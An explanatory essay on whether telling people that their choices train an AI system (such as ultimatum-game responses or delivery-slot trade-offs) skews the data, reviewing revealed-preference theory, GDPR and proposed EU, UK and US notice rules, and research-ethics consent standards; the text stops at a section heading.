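# Telling people that their behaviour trains AI, and whether the data stay valid

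## How AI learns from choices, and why telling people creates a problem

Some AI systems learn what people value from records of their choices. Suppose a system will split sums of money between strangers. Its developers may not know which splits people will accept, so they collect examples instead of programming a fixed rule such as an even split. They offer each volunteer a share of $10, explain that a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, and record who accepts. A learning algorithm then uses the answers to estimate the smallest share people will accept, and the finished system bases its proposals on that estimate.

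In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) told some participants that their answers would train an AI and did not tell the others. A person who knows that her answer will shape later offers has a reason to answer differently, so it is unclear what her answer measures.

Behavioural data are records of what people chose or did, as opposed to what they say they value. Value learning means using human behaviour or judgements to infer what an AI system should aim at. Researchers already try it on decisions with higher stakes than $10. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked each participant roughly 40 questions, most of them choices between two alternatives, and used the answers to design a policy for allocating donor hearts. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful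 Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which people decided, 60 times a day for ten days, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as their number of dependents and how much they drank. These answers did not determine who received an organ, so they lie somewhere between behaviour and opinion. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) used data closer to pure behaviour. It trained an AI on an online cooking game in which a player could help a second chef, whose onions were farther from the stove, by leaving onions on a bridge.

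### From choices to preferences

Economists call the underlying inference revealed preference. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), option X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that includes Y. The inference requires her to be consistent. If she takes X when she could have had Y, she should never take Y and leave X when both are available.

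The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable mental quantities and work from choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that sufficiently consistent choices imply a utility function, a rule that assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use these functions to predict choices in situations they have not observed. An AI system that allocates goods relies on the same step, because its developers can observe answers to only a handful of offers and the system will have to make splits that nobody in the training data was offered.

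Many products, such as film recommenders, only need to know what each customer likes for himself. A system that divides money or care between people has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so it also needs to know their social preferences, meaning the weight each person gives to fairness and other people's payoffs alongside her own payoff. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) defines a purely selfish person as someone whose utility depends only on her own material payoff. The utility of a person with social preferences also depends on the payoff of at least one other person, so she will give up money to raise someone else's payoff, or in some cases to lower it. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have such preferences, so a system that assumed self-interest would be wrong about most of the people it learned from.

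### Two games with ten dollars

Experimenters study social preferences with simple games played for money, usually once and between anonymous strangers. Anonymity and the single round remove other motives for kindness, such as reputation or the hope of a favour in return.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Suppose the proposer has $10 and offers $2. If the responder accepts, she gets $2 and the proposer keeps $8. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept even one cent, so a rejection is evidence that she cares about something else.

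In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide $10 with a second player, who cannot reject the split. If the first player gives $3, he keeps $7, so a selfish player would give nothing.

The two games measure slightly different things. A proposer who offers $4 in the ultimatum game may be generous, or selfish and afraid of rejection. A dictator has no rejection to fear, which is one reason to accept Fehr and Charness's view that dictator games arguably give the cleanest measure of how much people weigh each other's payoffs. The responder's choice in the ultimatum game can show a willingness to pay to reduce another person's payoff, which a simple gift cannot show.

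A little algebra shows how a choice becomes a number. In the simplest two-person model that Fehr and Charness set out, a player who gets less than the other has the utility

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff,

where α, somewhere between −1 and 1, is the weight on the other's payoff. (A second weight, β, takes its place when the player is ahead.) A negative α means that she dislikes the other's gains when she is behind. Accepting $2 out of $10 is then worth (1 − α) × 2 + α × 8, or 2 + 6α, and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects only if α is below −1/3. By the same calculation an offer of $3 is worth 3 + 4α, and she accepts it as long as α is no lower than −3/4. Someone who rejects $2 and accepts $3 has therefore placed her α between −3/4 and −1/3, in two answers. If the learner settles on −1/2, it can go on to predict that she would reject anything under $12.50 out of $50, although nobody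 ever made her such an offer.

The model is too crude to explain the gift of $3. With a fixed β and a negative α, it implies that a dictator either keeps everything or gives exactly half, except at one value of β where he is indifferent. Explaining the gift requires a utility function with some curvature. But more elaborate models are still used to infer the weights that would make what a person did her best option.

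People also slip, hesitate and contradict themselves, and a learner that treated every answer as exact would soon find that no α fits them all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the usual remedy. The learner starts from a set of options and assumes that the person chooses among them in an approximately rational way, so that better options are more likely without being certain:

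probability of an option = exp(k × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(k × value) over all the options.

The number k measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and as k grows, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, giving more weight to hypotheses about her values under which her choice was likely.

Suppose the learner has only two hypotheses about a responder, that she is selfish (α = 0) or that she minds being behind (α = −1/2), and gives them equal prior probability. With k = 1 and values in dollars, a selfish responder would reject $2 by mistake about 12% of the time, while one who minds being behind would reject it about 73% of the time. After a single rejection, the probability that she minds being behind should rise from 50% to about 86%.

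All of this assumes that the learner knows what the person was choosing between, which is a well-known weakness of revealed preference. Beck retells an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, and an observer concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. But Sam thought it was avocado cream. The observer inferred the wrong preference because he was mistaken about what Sam believed. Critics take such cases to show that a preference cannot simply be a pattern in choices. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, resists that conclusion but concedes that the theory must include some of the chooser's mental states when it describes the options. So defenders and critics of the theory agree, for practical purposes, that an observer needs to know what people thought they were choosing.

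Telling a responder that an AI will learn from her answer changes the options she is choosing between, even though the screen shows the same two buttons. Before, she chose between $2 and nothing. Now her choice also teaches the AI whether $2 is acceptable. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options may draw worse inferences about what people want. An algorithm that still treats her answer as a choice between $2 and nothing runs that risk.

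Different beliefs need not ruin the data if the learner can model them. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), simulated people with the same goals made different choices because they held different beliefs. The method still recovered their shared goals because its model of choice had a separate term for what each person expected to happen next. To do the same, a developer has to know what a responder believes about the training and how much she cares about it, and a record of acceptances and rejections contains neither.

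### What the data are valid for

A notice is a statement telling people that an AI system will train on their behaviour. Behaviour is aware when the person knows this and unaware when they do not. If someone clicks past a notice without reading it, their behaviour is still unaware, even if the developer's records show that they were notified.

The awareness effect is the difference between how the same people behave in the same situation when they know about the training and when they don't. For example, if a hypothetical group would reject an offer of $2 four times in ten without knowing about the training and six times in ten knowing about it, the awareness effect is two more rejections in ten. If the developers instead compare everyone who agreed to the training with everyone who was there before the notice went up, they mix the effect of knowing with the effect of who agreed.

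Validity is the degree to which data measure what their users take them to measure, so it is always relative to a stated target. Zilberstein and colleagues make this point about heart transplants. Earlier work commonly had people choose between patient A and patient B. Those choices may be good evidence of which patient people would put first but poor evidence of what they want the transplant system to achieve on waiting-list deaths, survival after surgery or equity. The researchers argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends, so they had participants compare outcomes of the whole system instead.

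The developers of the money-splitting system could want to learn several things. They may want to predict which offers people will accept in ordinary life, where nobody is thinking about AI training. The natural evidence for that is how people behave when they don't know about the training, and any effect of knowing is an error. They may want to estimate the weights, such as α, that people put on each other's payoffs. Or they may want to know how people think the system should split money, in which case an answer from someone who knows it will train the system is arguably the right kind of evidence. Rejections in the ultimatum game would be an indirect guide to that last question even if nobody had heard of any training, because the responder has her own money at stake and the system will be dividing money between other people.

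### Three claims that conflict

The problem comes from three claims, each of them plausible:

1. Developers must tell people when their behaviour trains an AI system.
2. Telling people changes how they behave.
3. The learner needs the behaviour of people who do not know.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that privacy regulations increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training, and that the disclosure may itself alter the behaviour they collect. The same researchers found in ultimatum game experiments that people's choices can change when they know they are training AI. The need for people to be unaware of the training usually goes unstated. It is implied by the assumption that human behaviour used for training is unbiased, which Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) attribute to many AI models in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. A developer who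 treats the records as a plain reading of people's preferences is assuming that collecting them did not alter those preferences.

Together, the claims leave the developer with no valid data. If she tells people and they take it in, their aware behaviour differs from what they would otherwise have done, which is what the learner needs. A larger sample does not help. Random slips of the kind that k describes tend to average out over many answers, but if the notice shifts the average, that shift remains however many people she adds. The harm depends on the size of the shift and on how the data are used. For example, a change of a few cents in the smallest acceptable offer would hardly matter to a system that proposes splits in whole dollars.

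Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three, so resolving the conflict requires denying or weakening at least one. Denying that developers must tell people means defending the collection of data without their knowledge, or at least arguing that a vaguer or later statement is enough. Denying that telling people changes their behaviour means showing that awareness has a negligible effect on the choices in question, or arranging the collection so that people have little reason to act differently. Denying that the learner needs records of how people behave when unaware means showing that an estimate of that behaviour can replace the records, or that choices people make knowingly are as good to learn from, or perhaps better.

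## What data-protection law requires people to be told

Developers' duty to tell people that their behaviour trains an AI system comes mainly from data-protection law. The most detailed statute is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It governs personal data, meaning information about a person who is or could be identified. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

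Suppose a grocery app has more orders on Friday evenings than its vans can deliver. It asks some customers who have already booked whether they would move to Saturday for a €2 credit, so that a household without a car can have the Friday slot. The company logs each answer under the customer's account and wants to use the answers to train a model that will later assign the slots itself. The answers show how much customers will give up for strangers. The company worries about an awareness effect.

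### Purpose and legal basis

Under the general principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, controllers must handle data transparently and collect it only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", a principle called purpose limitation. Rearranging this Friday's deliveries and training a model that will determine who gets a van next year are separate purposes. If the company already plans the training when it asks its customers the question, it must specify that purpose then.

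The company also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Performance of its contract with the customer does not suit this purpose well, because the company can deliver the groceries without training an AI. A public authority might rely on its public tasks, but the realistic options for a private company are the customer's consent and the company's own "legitimate interests".

The law distinguishes consent from notice. A customer need not respond to a notice, but consent is her own decision, which she must make freely and by a clear action and can later withdraw. A company that relies on consent may train only on data from customers who said yes. This creates consent selection, the difference between people who agree to the use of their data and people who refuse. A company that relies on legitimate interests can start with everyone's data and remove the data of those who object. Companies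 must give notice in both cases. Because the GDPR defines consent as informed, a company cannot rely on consent without telling customers about the training.

The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national regulators, addressed in Opinion 28/2024 when an AI model counts as anonymous, when legitimate interests can support its development and use, and what follows if the training was unlawful (EDPB, 2024). Companies were pleased that the opinion confirmed legitimate interests as a possible basis but had hoped for more practical solutions, according to Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

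To rely on legitimate interests, a company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned. Their reasonable expectations matter in the weighing. A shopper expects the app to record her orders but may well not expect it to study her generosity. The EDPB adds that meeting the formal duty to inform is not enough in itself to make a use reasonably expected. If the grocery company doesn't tell shoppers about the training, it breaches that duty and also makes its legal basis for the training harder to defend.

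The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test in May 2025, after a consumer organisation asked it to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, holding in summary proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It gave weight to Meta's in-app notices and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Days earlier, Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, had reported that the company had improved its notices, simplified its objection form and left more time between the notice and the training. Users had written most of these posts before they saw the notice, so neither the court nor the regulator had to consider whether notice would make the data less valid.

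A separate rule in the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent to store or read information on a user's device, such as a phone (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The app needs the customer's answer to rearrange her delivery, so it can probably collect that without asking for consent. If it also measured how long she hesitated before tapping, purely to improve the model, it would probably need her consent.

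### What the company must say when it records a choice

Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned. When it obtains the data, the controller must tell her its identity and contact details, the purposes and legal basis, any legitimate interests it relies on, and who will receive the data. It must also tell her how long it will keep the data and what rights she has. If the finished model will make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on her, the controller must also give her meaningful information about the model's logic.

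For the grocery app, the part about training could be short:

"When you keep or give up a delivery slot, we use your answer to train a system that will decide who gets slots. You can object in Settings."

The company would have to supply the other details nearby, for instance through a link.

The guidelines on transparency (2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU regulators, treat observing people with cameras or software as collecting data from them, so the looser rules for data from other sources do not apply. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. It reasoned that under the looser rules passengers would learn nothing at the moment of filming, which could allow hidden surveillance. A log of what customers tap in an app is hard to distinguish from that footage, so Article 13 almost certainly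 governs behavioural data that a developer gathers itself.

### Choices the company recorded before it thought of training

Suppose instead that two years ago the company started moving slots just to cope with busy Fridays, and only now thinks of training a model. Training would be a new purpose, and Article 13 requires the controller to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission repeats this requirement in *The right to be informed (transparency)*.

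Timing matters a great deal for validity because a notice sent today cannot change choices that customers have already made without knowing about any training. The company can tell everyone, wait for objections and then train on this earlier behaviour. Some customers will object, so consent selection remains, but the records left contain no awareness effect.

The new purpose still has to be lawful. Unless the company obtains consent or a specific law allows the reuse, it must show that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Using people's answers to decide who gets a delivery slot is fairly close to the original purpose of managing slots,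 but using them to decide who gets a loan would be much harder to justify.

This works only for a genuinely new purpose. If an internal plan from January describes the model, the company cannot collect answers in February and claim in March that training on them is further use. It also works only once, because after the company has told its customers about the training, anything they do may be influenced by knowing about it. The old records, meanwhile, gradually stop describing current customers, prices and delivery problems.

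### Whether a company may stay silent because notice would distort the data

Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR contains an exemption that seems to fit this problem, but it covers only data that a controller gets from somewhere other than the person concerned. The controller normally has to inform people within a month. It need not do so where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, or where informing them is "likely to render impossible or seriously impair" the objectives of the processing. It must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

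Article 13 has no such exemption. The duty lapses only to the extent that the person already has the information, according to a comparison of current and proposed law by EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups. Article 23 lets national legislators restrict the duty for aims such as preventing crime, but a company cannot exempt itself to get cleaner data.

The split between the two articles makes the serious-impairment exemption nearly useless for value learning. Notice can distort only the choices people make after receiving it, and when a controller receives records from someone else, the choices in them have already been made. Telling people cannot change those records, though it might lead some to object, or to behave differently later if the records keep coming. Even then, the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines require a controller to show that giving the basic information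 would by itself "nullify" the objectives, and that the processing is otherwise fair and has a legal basis. A bias of a few percentage points that the developer could estimate and correct would hardly meet that standard.

The grocery company cannot avoid Article 13 by giving the work to an AI developer. If the developer receives identifiable records from the company's app, Article 14 applies to the developer, but the company must still tell its customers the purpose and the recipient. If the developer puts its own code in the app and decides what the code collects, it is collecting data directly from the customers, so Article 13 applies to the developer.

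### Research exemptions, existing and proposed

Calling the project research relaxes some rules but does not remove the duty to inform people under Article 13. Under Article 5, further use for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as collecting no more data than it needs and removing identities where possible. Article 89 also allows national or EU law to limit certain rights, including the rights of access and objection, where they would seriously impair the research, but the duty to inform under Article 13 is not among them. An ethics board's waiver of consent to take part in a study does not remove that duty either.

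The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has relaxed the duty to inform a little further. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a controller that collected data directly from people may reuse the data for research without informing each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Factors in judging the effort include the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The controller must still publish the information. Commercial research can count as scientific under the act, but a company with a working email address for every customer would struggle to show that writing to them takes disproportionate effort.

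In the amended UK chapter *Rights of the data subject*, serious impairment appears as a ground for exemption in Article 14, now separate from disproportionate effort. The act did not add it to Article 13. So UK law, like EU law, gives no exemption to a company that wants to record its own customers' choices and fears that telling them would change the result.

The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. As EDRi's comparison shows, under a new paragraph in Article 13, a controller processing data for scientific research would not have to inform people if doing so was impossible, took disproportionate effort, or was likely to prevent or seriously impair the research's objectives. The proposal also defines scientific research broadly. The research could apply existing knowledge in new ways and serve a commercial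 interest, but it would have to aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing and meet the ethical standards of its field.

Under that text, the grocery company could argue that the training is research and point to experiments in which awareness changed people's choices. The argument would be weak if the company kept its results secret and used them only to run its vans, and stronger if it published a study with a university. The company would also need evidence that notice did serious damage in its own setting. The natural way to get that evidence is to tell some customers and compare them with others, which already shows that the project can go ahead with some disclosure.

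The member states' draft position from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrows the proposal by confining the exemption to further research by the same controller. It also defines scientific research more strictly, as autonomous and independent work that follows a systematic method and produces verifiable results. The draft article appears to keep the words about serious impairment, although the recital explaining it mentions only impossibility and disproportionate effort. Confining the exemption to further use brings back the problem of timing, because the exemption would mostly cover choices that people have already made.

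Another proposed exemption would not help the app either. It covers simple relationships in which the customer can be assumed to know who holds her data and why. The Council's draft gives the example of a craftsman and his clients, and it excludes controllers that process large amounts of personal data.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has its own position, and Cornelißen gives February 2027 as the expected date. Parliament is divided on what counts as research. Wyber (2026) describes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* some amendments that would expressly include the training of AI systems and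 others that would expressly exclude it. The two members leading the work have tabled opposing definitions.

The October text would also state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, which would settle much of the argument about whether training needs consent. Companies would still have to give notice. According to Cornelißen, safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis.

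| Law or proposal | Could serious impairment excuse silence about data collected from the person? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 13 | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 13 as amended in 2025 | No |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Yes, for scientific research |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Apparently, but only for further research by the same controller |

### When anonymous data escape these duties

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer that never collects personal data owes no notice under it. For example, a shop terminal could ask passers-by whether they would give up a delivery slot, and store only "keep" or "give up". If nobody could reasonably link an answer to a person, the developer could train on the answers without a GDPR notice, though research ethics might still require telling people.

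The grocery app is different because it logs answers under customers' accounts. The data are personal when they are collected, so the company has a duty to inform customers at that point, even if it removes the names a week later.

Replacing names with codes does not remove the duty to tell people either. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed coded versions to the consultancy Deloitte. The court accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But it held that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. The ruling concerned the data-protection regulation for EU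 institutions, whose wording on this point closely follows the GDPR. So if the grocery company sent coded answers to an outside developer, it would still have to tell its customers that it was sharing them, even though the developer might have no duties under the GDPR.

A trained model can also contain personal data. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must assess each claim of anonymity individually. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant. A model that keeps only a few average weights on other people's payoffs could easily meet this test, but one that stores a profile of each customer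 could not.

Developers must tell people about the training at the start, even if the resulting model is fully anonymous. According to the opinion, the later use of such a model may fall outside the GDPR even if its developer trained it unlawfully. Regulators can still act on the unlawful training and, depending on the case, may fine the developer or order it to delete the data, or even the model.

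### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a February 2024 post, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The post is not binding, but the FTC has brought cases on the same grounds. In 2023 it settled with the genetic-testing company 1Health.io, which it accused of retroactively changing its policy to widen data sharing without properly telling existing customers. In 2021 it also required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete algorithms developed from users' photos.

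If the grocery app's policy said that answers were used only to arrange deliveries, the company could not safely change the policy quietly and then train on the old answers. The FTC's argument about quiet changes would not apply if the policy had clearly mentioned training from the start. The company could still deceive people by burying the disclosure or contradicting it elsewhere, but a rule against deception is a narrower protection than a general duty to inform everyone when collecting their data.

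State laws fill part of the gap. Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025, and since July 2026 companies covered by the act have had to state in their privacy notice whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This wording is oddly narrow for value learning, because it leaves out other kinds of model. A company that trains a small model to assign delivery slots would not have to mention it under this provision, though the act's general rules would still require the company to describe its purposes for processing personal data.

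California has a training-data law with a similar limit. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The law doesn't cover the allocation model, which doesn't generate text, images or similar content. The summary also appears on the developer's website, where a shopper deciding about her Friday delivery has no particular reason to look.

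California's general privacy act is more relevant to the app. Covered businesses must tell consumers, at or before collection, what categories of personal information they collect and for what purposes. They may not use the information for an incompatible new purpose without new notice. Training an allocation model is a use of the data whether or not the model is generative, so a Californian version of the grocery app would have to disclose a purpose that covers training.

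### How specific, prominent and early the notice must be

Notices in the EU must be specific. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor practice, because readers cannot tell what the services are or how their data will help develop them. The guidelines also discourage words such as "may" and "might" where a company could be definite. By that standard, the grocery company should say that it uses customers' answers to train a system that allocates delivery slots, because "improving your experience" would be too vague.

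But Article 13 does not require the company to explain how each answer will change the model, or to tell customers which answer would make the system more generous. The company can describe the purpose accurately without inviting customers to teach the model. If it trains on one in ten answers, chosen at random, it can describe that procedure precisely even though no customer knows whether her own answer will be used.

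How prominently a company should disclose a use of data depends partly on how surprising that use is. Article 12 of the GDPR requires a concise and easily accessible form and plain language. Guidance for researchers by the EU-funded project PANELFIT (2022) adds that the text should suit the average participant, who should not have to search for it, and suggests testing drafts on readers. Companies may put the essentials on a first screen and the details behind a link. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the first layer should include the uses that affect people most or could surprise them, which probably covers training an allocation model on customers' generosity. A company relying on legitimate interests must also present the right to object clearly and separately from other information. It does not have to prove that every customer read the notice, and many people do not read such notices.

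If the company already plans a use, it must tell customers about it no later than when it collects the data. For a new use of old data, it must tell them before that use begins, and the guidelines call for a longer interval when the use is more intrusive or less expected. Article 13 sets no limit on how early a notice may come. The company could tell customers about the training when they open an account, months before it first asks anyone to give up a Friday slot, and it would not have to repeat the message beside the button as long as they still have the information. However, the guidelines advise controllers to consider reminders when processing continues for a long time. A company that wants its customers to know about the training without having it in mind at every choice therefore has considerable freedom over timing and wording before it needs any exemption.

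## What research ethics requires participants to be told

Research ethics can require disclosure even where data-protection law does not apply. A university that records anonymous choices may not have to notify anyone under the GDPR, but it generally still needs participants' informed consent, meaning that they agree to take part after learning what the research involves.

Suppose a university lab pays volunteers to play the dictator game with $10. The lab will give their choices to a software company, which will use them to train a system that divides a hardship fund among students. The lab suspects that volunteers will give away more if they know this, so it wants its consent form to mention only "a study of decision-making", which is true but leaves out the fund.

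### What informed consent involves

Much of the American approach comes from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reprints it in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose researchers kept effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to avoid interrupting the project. It based informed consent on respect for persons, which researchers fail to show if they withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgment and have no compelling reason to do so.

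The commission also considered how much information is enough. Doctors often tell patients whatever is customary in their field, but custom is an inadequate guide for research, which takes place where no common understanding exists yet. Malpractice law looked to what a reasonable patient would want to know, but a volunteer may want to know more because she is taking a risk without needing the procedure. The commission tentatively suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, under which people should be told enough to decide whether they want to help further knowledge. A volunteer in the hardship-fund study would also be agreeing to help build a product, which is different from agreeing to further knowledge.

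The Common Rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), turns these principles into duties for research that US federal agencies conduct or support. Researchers must give people the information a reasonable person would want to make an informed decision about whether to participate. The consent form must begin with a concise account of the main reasons for and against taking part. It must also cover the purposes of the research, its length, procedures, risks and benefits, and the right to leave without penalty.

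If the researchers collect identifiable private information, the form must also say either that researchers might remove identifiers and use the data in future studies without asking again, or that they will not. Where appropriate, researchers must tell people that their biospecimens, such as blood samples, may be used for commercial profit, but the list has no matching item for records of behaviour. The lab could therefore cover every item on the list without mentioning the software company. Only the general duty to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know would require the lab to mention it.

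Canada's national policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2* (2022), comes closer to covering this case directly. It generally requires researchers to give participants information including who the sponsor is, any possibility of commercialisation, and how the data are expected to be used. A Canadian lab that already planned to train AI on the data would have to say so or ask its ethics board for an exception.

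Both codes also allow broad consent, in which people agree to types of future research not yet planned in detail. Under the Common Rule, the description must be detailed enough for a reasonable person to expect that their consent covers the research later done. Few people who agreed to "future research on decision-making" would expect that to include a system that awards hardship grants. Researchers must also tell people that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they might have refused.

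### When researchers may withhold information

Some studies cannot work if participants know what the researchers are looking at. TCPS 2 gives the example of a study of whether people return a wallet that someone drops in the street. The codes therefore allow exceptions, but to qualify, a study has to meet every condition in the relevant row of the table. The table includes the American Psychological Association (APA) standard on deception because psychologists often treat a hidden purpose as a form of deception.

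| Code | Need to withhold | Limits on harm | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | Incomplete disclosure is truly necessary to achieve the research goals | No undisclosed risk is more than minimal | An adequate plan to debrief people, when appropriate, and to share results with them |
| Common Rule, general waiver or alteration | The research could not practicably go ahead without it, or without identifiable data if it uses them | The research involves no more than minimal risk, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare | Further relevant information, whenever appropriate |
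| APA, Standard 8.07 | The study's significant prospective value justifies deception, and no effective alternative is feasible | No deception about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress | An explanation as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, with the right to withdraw data |
| TCPS 2, Article 3.7A | Prior consent would make it impossible or impracticable to address the question properly, and the researchers define the change precisely | The research involves no more than minimal risk, and the change is unlikely to harm participants' welfare | Debriefing and a chance to withdraw data, whenever possible, practicable and appropriate |

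The Belmont Report adds that researchers must answer direct questions truthfully, so a volunteer who asks whether her choices will train an AI must get an honest answer. It suggests that it is often enough to tell people that some features of the study won't be revealed until it ends. It also distinguishes cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from cases where it would only inconvenience the investigator.

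The lab would have most trouble showing that withholding information is necessary. TCPS 2 defines "impracticable" as undue hardship that jeopardises the research, and it requires researchers to choose a design with fuller disclosure if one would achieve their aims. The lab would therefore have to show that no design that told participants more could produce usable data, even if it measured and corrected for the awareness effect.

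Researchers who study the awareness effect itself have a better case for not telling participants about AI training, because they need a group that isn't thinking about it. But they can leave that group's choices out of the training data, and then they have no training to disclose to it.

The Common Rule also limits what an ethics board can let researchers leave out. The board can waive informed consent altogether, or it can alter it by letting researchers omit particular items. If it only alters consent, it must keep the general requirements, including the duty to tell participants what a reasonable person would want to know. If AI training is a fact of that kind, the lab cannot run an ordinary consent process and delete the sentence about the fund. It would need a full waiver, which is awkward to request for volunteers it is already asking to sign up.

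A city government might get a waiver more easily than a university. A separate waiver covers research that state or local officials conduct or approve on public benefit and service programmes. The board must find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, but the research need not be minimal risk. A city could apply for this waiver to study new ways of allocating its own hardship grants, even though these decisions can matter a great deal to the people who need the grants.

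### Whether AI training is a fact people need to know

A fact is material if it could reasonably affect someone's decision to take part. The argument that AI training is material goes as follows:

1. Researchers must tell volunteers what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part.
2. A reasonable person would want to know that her choices will help to build a system that makes decisions about other people, because she might refuse to help.
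3. The volunteers' choices will help to build such a system.
4. The lab must therefore tell them.

The first premise is close to the wording of the Common Rule. Earlier APA principles, reproduced in Fresno State's *The Ethical Principles*, similarly required investigators to disclose everything that might reasonably be expected to influence willingness to participate. The third premise is true because the company wants the choices for training.

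Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A volunteer might believe that a person should hear each student's story before deciding on a grant. She might distrust the company. Or she might keep $9 of the $10 because her rent is due, and be appalled to learn that a hardship fund will treat this as a model of how to share. If the lab says nothing, she cannot act on any of these ordinary concerns, and she loses a choice she had good reason to want.

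The argument is strong for uses that researchers plan, reasonably strong for uses they can foresee, and weak for uses that nobody could have guessed. The hardship fund is a planned use, since the lab knows about it and has arranged to supply the data for it. Extending the argument to every possible use would require far too much disclosure, because no consent form could list everything that readers might do with a finding. For example, a charity could read an ordinary paper on generosity and change how it asks for money, which some volunteers might dislike.

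Another objection is that, among thousands of volunteers, one person's data may change almost nothing about what the trained system does. That gives each participant less reason to worry about the effect of taking part, but people often care about what they contribute to as well as what they change. For example, someone can reasonably refuse to sign a petition that already has enough signatures.

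In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg tested how the details of a study affect people's willingness to take part. In their experiment, 157 people each rated 12 descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to a language model. The descriptions varied in seven respects, including the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether the conversations would train a model. Anonymisation and explicit consent made people more willing to take part, while longer storage and wider access made them less willing. To the researchers' surprise, using the data for model training or personalisation also made people more willing.

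This result counts against the idea that most people would refuse, but it supports the claim that training is material. A fact that changes how willing people are to take part bears on their decision, whether it makes them more or less willing. Some people may also refuse even when average willingness rises. The participants were rating hypothetical studies, though, and the training was on conversations with a chatbot. They might feel differently about training a system that decides which students get money.

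The people most likely to object may also be easy to miss in an average. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their experiences and frustrations with AI, and one of the types they describe is the "reluctant data contributor". Interviews with 12 people recruited for their involvement with AI cannot show how common such reluctance is, but they are evidence that it exists outside philosophers' examples.

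### Minimal risk, anonymity and debriefing

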